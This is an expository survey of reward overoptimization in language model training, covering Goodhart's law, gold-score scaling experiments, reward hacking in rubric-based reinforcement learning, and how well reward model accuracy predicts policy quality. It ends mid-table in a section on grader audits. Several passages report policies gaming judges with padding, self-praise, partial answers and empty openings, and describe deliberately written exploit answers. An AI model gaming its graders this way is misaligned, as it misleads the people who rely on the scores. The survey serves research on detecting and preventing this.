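Suppose a grader scores answers from 0 to 10. It scores 99 percent of a model's answers accurately, and none of those deserves more than a 9. The other 1 percent are worthless, but it gives them a 10. If two models both write worthless answers 1 percent of the time, the grader still ranks the models correctly. But if a developer samples 500 answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 99.3 percent chance that it will be worthless. Reinforcement learning leads to the same result more gradually.

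This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the problem in monetary policy in 1975. It is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only random error. Let X be the quality of an answer and let the proxy be X̂ = X + Z, where Z is noise that does not depend on quality. The answers with the highest proxy scores then tend to be both good and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a general formula for the expected quality of an answer with a given proxy score. If X and Z are normally distributed and both average zero, it reduces to

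$$\text{expected quality} = \text{proxy score} \times \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}$$

where σ_X² and σ_Z² are the variances of quality and noise. Suppose these are 1 and 0.25. The fraction is then 0.8, so an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected quality of 2.4. If the noise varies as much as quality does, the expected quality is only 1.5. In both cases a higher proxy score still means higher expected quality. The developer gets less improvement than the proxy suggests, but further optimisation does no harm.

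Quality falls only if the grader's errors grow as the policy changes. In *extremal* Goodhart, they grow because the policy produces answers unlike any in the grader's training data. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. Suppose the answers in the training data have at most 300 words, and every 100 words add one point of quality. The grader learns to give one point per 100 words. But beyond 300 words, each additional 100 words lowers quality by one point. If the policy learns to write 800-word answers, the grader gives them 8 points for length, although the length actually contributes −2.

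*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In *adversarial* Goodhart, the policy manipulates the grader. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned against extrapolating their results to more capable systems.

### The gold-score experiments

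Tracking how quality rises and falls during training takes far more human judgments than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced the human raters with a large reward model, the *gold* model, which had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

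They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-N sampling the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score, counted from zero for the initial policy, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α reflects the benefit of following the proxy, and β reflects how quickly its errors outweigh that benefit. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

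The gold score peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-N, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1, where the score is βd.

The constants in this example are invented for illustration. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-N sampling peaks at a gold score of 1.25 when d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Ten samples already reach 0.90, and 60,000 samples lower the score to 1.16. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79 when ln d = 1.5, or d ≈ 4.5, and the whole gain is gone by d = 12.2. The proxy score would keep rising in both cases, so a developer who tracked only the proxy would have no reason to stop.

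#### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same across reward model sizes while β fell steadily as size grew, so larger models mainly delayed and softened the decline.

More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

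A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Many developers add a KL penalty to the reward to prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score that the policy reached at a given divergence, but not the gold score. It affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

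They also used the formula to estimate how much new preference labels would help. If a developer splits training into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and retrains the reward model on new preferences between rounds, the total gain rises by βd ln k. In the example above, one retraining halfway to the peak (k = 2) would raise the gold score at the peak distance from 1.79 to about 3.0. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the experiments did not test.

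### The same hump without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, yet it produces a similar decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tested three direct preference methods, each with seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose constraints, models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

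Gao's reinforcement learning formula, with the win rate in place of the gold score, fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as KL divergence grows, but weak evidence for any particular formula. A developer could not easily find the peak from training statistics, because neither the training loss nor the accuracy in telling preferred responses from rejected ones was closely related to the win rate.

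### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao's curves do not specify how far a developer can safely go with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address this with a simple model. Every possible response has a quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses are suitable for any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most K. The average gain in quality then cannot exceed

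$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first limit comes from the KL budget. Staying within K nats of the initial policy is roughly like picking the best of e^K responses. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 ln N) above average, so the gain in this case is about σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a fraction p of them suit the prompt, the developer has about 2pM relevant responses and knows nothing about the quality of the others.

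With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second limit is 7.6 nats, and a larger KL budget does not raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 9.9 nats and the largest possible gain by only 14 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They report that it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance and fitted better than the alternatives. However, the formula levels off at the data limit instead of falling, so it describes the most a developer can gain but not the damage from optimising too much. The theory also assumes that a comparison gives information only about the responses compared, while an actual reward model generalises to similar responses, sometimes wrongly.

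### Rubrics as training rewards

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model judge checks each answer against a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. The policy can exploit the judge's mistakes in applying the criteria or what the criteria leave out, even though explicit criteria might seem harder to exploit than a reward model.

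#### Weak and strong judges

To separate the two problems, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions with two judges, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, provided the gold score by applying the same rubrics to the same answers. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent of both.

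At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and calculated how often all three panel judges rejected that credit:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, the policy trained with the weak judge was therefore mostly learning how to get undeserved credit. The difference between the two models also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end of training.

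The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit for meeting only part of a criterion, treated unstated content as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the precise claim. Using the stronger judge therefore reduced the problem but did not remove its causes. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so some of the details could be due to chance differences between runs.

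They also found a warning sign that can be measured without an outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable the same answers became when the rubric was removed from the prompt. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. Within each run, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or very near it.

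#### What the rubric leaves out

A strong judge cannot penalise faults that the rubric does not mention. Mahmoud and colleagues had the gold panel compare the original model with the medical model trained under the strong judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same three judges worked without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent.

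On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. The rubrics may explain this, because about 90 percent of their weight was on things an answer should contain and under 9 percent was on errors or faults it should avoid. A model can score well on what an answer should contain by adding material, and the trained models did write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

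This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric. The panel's preference may also partly reflect the lower scores that recent judges gave padded answers in bias tests, but that would hardly explain the larger number of false claims. Using a better judge still roughly halved the decline in overall quality on medical questions and reduced it even more on science questions.

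#### Planted biases

In an ordinary training run, a judge may have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias. Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against a rubric, and this served as the gold score. The training reward added 0.5 to this score whenever the same model, acting as a second judge, detected a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format.

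The policy, Qwen3-4B, exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, with its training reward climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. The exploitation began as early as step 68, for blessings in medical answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task. It tended to begin sooner when the feature accompanied good answers early in training, probably because the policy was then learning both together. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

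Wang and colleagues then built a language model agent that reads the training logs without access to the clean score. It found the exploitation in all six runs by comparing early answers with late ones, while monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. The best version's estimates of when exploitation began fell outside the reference intervals by a total of 11 steps. These runs were a fairly easy case because each had a single strong, planted bias, and the researchers left mixtures of biases to later work.

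### Changing and repairing the rubric

A fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. If thousands of rubrics ask for a well-organised answer, a policy can satisfy them all with the same bulleted template. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. All answers to a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so that their rewards stayed comparable. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the gold judge Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a Qwen3 policy with 8 billion parameters, the gold scores on separate benchmarks were:

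| Criteria removed | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, the medical gold score peaked around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72 percent. Dropout reduced this decline but did not prevent it. On science questions, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Dropout hardly changed the peak scores, so it is most useful to a developer who cannot tell when to stop training.

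Dropping 60 percent of the criteria gave slightly worse medical results than dropping none. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them independently, because a near-duplicate left in place can keep rewarding the same trick. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Better rubrics might prevent some exploitation before training starts, but language models often write the rubrics and make mistakes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. In one, the model must give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents contain no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%", as if an absence of trials meant a probability of zero. An answer with this figure scored 100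 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues tested rubrics without training a policy. They had Claude Opus 5 write answers designed to exploit each rubric, and Claude Haiku 4.5 score them alongside honest ones. Claude Opus 5 also served as the gold judge, checking the answers against a list of permitted and prohibited claims. A rubric failed if a dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 tasks, and their failure rates ranged from 8 to 26 percent. On 45 especially difficult tasks, even the best model's rubrics failed 36 percent of the time, while rubrics based on the lists of permitted claims never failed. Telling three of the models to reward faithfulness to the evidence lowered their failure rates on these tasks from 36 to 22 percent, from 42 to 36 and from 67 to 49. Only the last change was clearly larger than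 chance, and only before correcting for the three comparisons.

Deliberately attacking a rubric can also help repair it. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Rubric Armor* (2026), a language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, confirms the defect, and revises the rubric until the answer loses credit. The researchers trained three small Qwen models with rubrics from five methods, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. But GPT-4.1 judged the finished models, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had applied the rubrics during training, so a preference shared by both could explain part of the advantage. The comparison covers only finished models, so it does not show whether their quality had peaked earlier in training.

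### Errors that the gold score shares

In all these experiments, the gold score comes from another grader. The gold score equals Q + B, where Q is true quality and B is the gold grader's bias, and the proxy score equals Q + B + E. Subtracting the gold score from the proxy score cancels B and leaves E, the part of the proxy's error that the gold grader does not share. If both graders reward a confident tone, and training makes the policy more confident but no more accurate, both scores rise together and the experiment shows no overoptimization.

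The gold model defined quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the experiments show how far a proxy can depart from the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Wang and colleagues' experiment has a similar limit. It reveals the planted bias, but the clean score includes any biases Qwen3.5-27B already had.

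One result from Wang and colleagues suggests how a judge can miss damage that another test detects. After instruction training with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judge compares answers, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge gave it higher scores because of the style it had learned.

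A gold judge's scores can also fall when quality has not. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a constant bias would shift the gold curve without bending it downward. That is right, but a bias against some feature would bend the curve downward if training made that feature more common. The paper acknowledges that its two-judge test cannot rule this out, and it cites the repetitive, template-like answers as further evidence that quality really fell.

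The choice of gold judge can also change the measured failure rate. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, attack answers and scores, and changed only the gold judge. The share of rubrics that failed was 33 percent with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, 67 percent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three used the same lists of permitted and prohibited claims, so a mistake in a list could make all three judges wrong even where they agreed.

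Mahmoud and colleagues' panel depends less on any one model, but agreement studies have found that judges from different companies often make the same errors.

The clearest failures can be detected without a gold judge. In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues described a run in which a language model judge compared a policy's answers with reference answers. The policy's responses shrank to generic openings, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step, with no solution after them. The judge accepted these openings as correct, so the problem didn't show in the reward, though it would have been obvious to anyone who read a few responses. A gold judge with the same weakness would have accepted them too. Fluent answers with subtle errors are harder to spot, so to rule out a bias shared by both judges, a developer needs qualified people to grade answers from late in training without knowing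 either judge's score.

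## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better language model

Developers usually choose a reward model before they train a policy against it, because testing each candidate by training a policy would require a separate, expensive run. They compare the candidates on preference pairs held out from the reward models' own training. They measure either the Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs or, more commonly, *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 50 percent.

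Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of score differences. If one response scores 0.5, the pair counts as correct whether the preferred response scores 2.0 or 0.65. The Bradley-Terry loss does reflect the difference, at 0.20 for the wide gap and 0.62 for the narrow one. But both measures are averages over responses that other models or people wrote. The policy will write its own responses, which may all be much alike. A reward model that easily separates good answers from bad ones in the test data may give nearly equal scores to everything a particular policy writes.

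### Accuracy and the resulting policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran an early systematic test of whether accuracy predicts the quality of the policy. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each of the ten then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. The researchers measured how accurately each proxy reproduced the gold model's rankings, and how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when they optimised it against the proxy:

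$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the average gold score and π₀ is the initial policy. The other two policies are optimised against the proxy and against the gold model. If the initial policy scores 1, the proxy-optimised policy 2.5 and the gold-optimised policy 3, then optimising against the proxy gives 75 percent of the improvement from optimising against the gold model.

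Kendall's rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.66 for best-of-N sampling and 0.47 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Roughly, the more accurate of two proxies led to the better policy 83 percent of the time with best-of-N and 73 percent with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and stress that proxies of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The design probably favours accuracy as a predictor, because the ten reward models differed only in randomly reversed labels, whereas reward models from different developers also differ in their systematic biases.

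If a proxy's only fault were normally distributed random noise, its accuracy would determine how much of an apparent improvement was real. Wen and colleagues express this relation as an integral, which simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{f}$$

where f is the real share of the improvement in the proxy score, and π is the number, not a policy. An accuracy of 75 percent would mean that half of the improvement is real, and 85 percent would mean that about four fifths is. The best-of-N results included clear exceptions to this curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell however many responses the researchers sampled. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, although the accuracies were similar.

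Sampling the test responses from the model the policy started from did not consistently improve the predictions, and using five responses per prompt instead of two raised Spearman's correlation for best-of-N only from 0.64 to at most 0.68. The quality of the responses in the test pairs mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred response ranked near the top and the rejected one in the middle. This is probably because PPO soon moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, where the reward model has to make finer distinctions.

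### Why a perfect ranking can train slowly

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for why accuracy is not enough. Consider a policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately. In each small step of reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the *logit* of response y, the number that the policy converts into a probability, changes in proportion to

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

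where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Suppose the responses that the policy is likely to write all have nearly the same reward. For each of them, r(y) − r̄ is close to zero. For all other responses, π(y) is close to zero. Every product is therefore small, and the policy hardly changes.

*Reward variance* measures this spread as the average squared difference between a response's reward and r̄, over responses that the policy generates. The example below has three possible responses and two reward models that both score from 0 to 1. One ranks all three pairs correctly, and the other wrongly ranks C above B.

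| Response | How often the policy writes it | Accurate model: reward | Accurate model: change in logit | Flawed model: reward | Flawed model: change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 20% | 1.00 | +0.0032 | 1.00 | +0.1600 |
| B (middling) | 79.99% | 0.98 | −0.0031 | 0.00 | −0.1600 |
| C (worst) | 0.01% | 0.00 | −0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.0000 |

The flawed model moves the policy towards the best response about 50 times as fast as the accurate model does. The accurate model separates C sharply from the rest, but the policy almost never writes C, so the reward variance is only about 0.00016, compared with 0.16 for the flawed model.

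Razin and colleagues prove that the problem also affects policies that generate text token by token. The time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises this minimum tenfold. When the variance is low, the gradient is small and can grow only slowly.

To test the theory, they trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold score. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate proxy by compressing the gold scores without changing their order. The table shows some of the rewards they used, after putting them on a common scale:

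| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy trained on the dataset's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed gold score | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold score | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the increase in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Training on the compressed gold score gave much slower improvement than training on less accurate proxies. In the first couple of passes, training on one proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself.

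These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful. Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With a proxy, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall, as in other overoptimization experiments. Low variance does no harm in best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, which may partly explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

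#### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on what the policy writes, so the same reward model can have a high variance for one policy and a low variance for another. Suppose a weaker policy writes B and C 49 percent of the time each, and A 2 percent. The accurate model in the example moves this policy quickly from C to B. The flawed model, which was the better choice for the first policy, makes this one worse by moving it from B to C.

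Razin and colleagues found such reversals with four publicly available reward models and several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies. No single reward model gave the highest gold score for every policy. The least accurate of the four had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it produced the largest increase in its own score, but not the highest gold scores.

### Errors that help training

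A reward model's mistakes can be useful if they keep the policy away from mediocre answers. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a best response with a reward of 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and bad ones with −1. Suppose the policy writes the best response 1 percent of the time, the mediocre one 20 percent, and bad ones 79 percent. The average reward is −0.62, so the logit of the mediocre response initially rises about 18 times as fast as that of the best one, because the policy writes it more often. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre response for a very long time.

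If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, that response's logit no longer rises, and the policy moves towards the best response instead. The flawed model's score of 0 for response B in the earlier example is an error of this kind. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, and assumes that raising the probability of one response does not directly make similar ones more likely. If the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning it may not delay learning the best one.

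Other errors, such as a wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes, make little difference. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a *harm-aware accuracy*, which does not penalize a misranked pair if the rejected response scores below the policy's average reward. They tested it with 13 reward models and four small language models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, again with ArmoRM as the gold score. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations for all versions of accuracy were below 0.4, and some were negative.

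With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero. Still, these results give much less support than those of Wen and colleagues to the idea that a more accurate reward model trains a better language model. One likely reason is that these 13 reward models differed in more than the amount of label noise.

The same theory applies to rewards computed by code. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers let it learn both. In some other cases, half credit worked and rewarding only fully correct answers failed.

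### Benchmarks that test the trained policy

Most of these experiments use a reward model as the gold score. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), instead asked people to judge the trained policies. They had nine leading reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they turned the scores into preference pairs and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on them with direct preference optimisation. They then put the nine trained copies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes on these copies and three models without this training.

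The nine models scored between 1172 and 1216, compared with 1178 for the model before this training. Four scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The reward model's size was a poor predictor of the score. The 340-billion-parameter reward model led to the lowest score, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model led to a higher score than the 20-billion-parameter one from the same family (1204 against 1173).

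Frick and colleagues then checked which measurements of the reward models would have predicted these scores. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor, and their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, reached a correlation of 0.77. Results on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the scores. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing language models had almost no correlation with the scores. Such a ranking averages over many responses, so errors on individual pairs can cancel out, but training uses the individual pairs.

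A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the quality of the trained language model better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because the language model can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, which is plausible, but the evidence is thin. With nine reward models, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measurements, so the correlation for the best one is probably an overestimate, and they tested only one starting model and one training method.

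*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) covers both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. On most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. To test best-of-N sampling, the researchers had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of its choices.

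The results for PPO were different. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to give worse results, but above a certain level the score made little difference. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as one trained with direct preference optimisation, which averaged 60.3 on the tasks.

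The exceptions were reward models built from a different starting model than the policy, or trained on different prompts. Some had top benchmark scores but often failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model rather than use the finished reward model directly.

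The word "prerequisite" fits these 17 reward models better than reward models in general, because Razin and colleagues prove that even a very inaccurate reward model can sometimes produce fast improvement. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline. A developer who cannot identify that checkpoint might see larger differences between reward models.

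#### Tests on newer reward models

More recent reward models have the same problem. *R-Align* (2026) compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B as *generative reward models*, which are language models that write out a judgment instead of only producing a score. They performed similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and the human preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. Each was then used to train the same Qwen3 policy with 8 billion parameters. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but average performance on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Reward models with similar benchmark scores can therefore produce very different training results, although a single pair cannot show how often this happens.

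*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models produced better policies, but a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better policy. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was also about 3 percent higher with the larger reward model, but coding results differed by less than 1 percent. A developer could detect the growth in length during a short trial run, but not by testing the reward model on fixed pairs of responses.

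### What a low direct preference loss says

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to test, so the loss itself may seem a natural measure of progress. For one pair of responses, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_{\text{chosen}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where Δ is the change in a response's log-probability since training began and β is a constant that the developer sets. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls when the chosen response gains on the rejected one. It does not depend on which of them was more probable to begin with, or on whether the chosen response has become more probable. With β = 0.1, all three cases below have a loss of 0.20:

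| Rejected response's initial lead | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | +10 | −5 | The chosen response leads by 5 nats |
| 20 nats | +10 | −5 | The rejected response still leads by 5 nats |
| 10 nats | −5 | −20 | The chosen response leads by 5 nats, but is 148 times less probable than before |

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) calculate how low the loss must go to correct a ranking. If the rejected response initially leads by c nats, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss falls to −ln σ(βc) or below. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.13 for a lead of 20 nats and to 0.007 for a lead of 50. If the chosen response already leads by 20 nats, the ranking stays correct even if the loss rises to 2.1.

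Researchers trained GPT-2, a Pythia model and Llama 2 7B on a public set of preference pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the loss kept falling, but by the time the validation loss reached its minimum, the model had corrected less than 10 percent of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Four well-known finished models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40 to 42 percent of pairs on one dataset, or 53 to 54 percent after adjusting for length. With perfect optimisation, the median figures would have been between 73 and 99 percent.

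Chen and colleagues point out that these rankings do not measure answer quality. Preferred responses are often longer, and longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. A model may also write good answers without ranking two given responses correctly. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the Pythia model's own answers with a baseline's during training. At first, the win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together. Later, as the model moved further from its starting point, the ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was also still falling, so stopping training when that loss was lowest would not have prevented the decline.

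Other researchers have observed the outcome in the table's last row, where both responses become less probable. The lost probability must go to responses outside the training pairs, and the loss does not ensure that these are good. Adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the chosen response would directly penalise a drop in its probability, but would also pull the model towards that response's exact wording.

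Several later methods change the role of the starting model. Meng and colleagues removed it from the loss and required the chosen response to lead by a set margin. Chen and colleagues instead multiplied the starting model's influence by a factor between 0 and 2. At 0, a loss below 0.69 means that the model ranks the pair correctly, so the loss becomes a reliable guide to the ranking. However, ranking accuracy was less closely related to win rate when the starting model's influence was weaker, which made it a poorer guide to the quality of the answers that the model writes.

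Developers can also collect new preferences on the model's current answers and restart training from the current model, which keeps the training pairs close to what the model writes. Chen and colleagues suggest doing this when the win rate begins to diverge from the ranking accuracy. Developers can detect that divergence only if a person or an automated grader judges newly written answers throughout training.

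## Audits of tests and graders in use, and failures in deployed systems

A developer who has a grader judge new answers throughout training still depends on that grader being right, and graders in wide use have turned out to have faults that their makers missed. In an *audit*, experts re-examine the verdicts or the tests of a grader that people already rely on. They may find *false rejections*, where a correct answer failed, or *false acceptances*, where an answer passed although it was wrong or unusable. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers, and experts who checked every one would find the following:

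| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 80 | 780 |
| Faulty answers | 100 | 120 | 220 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

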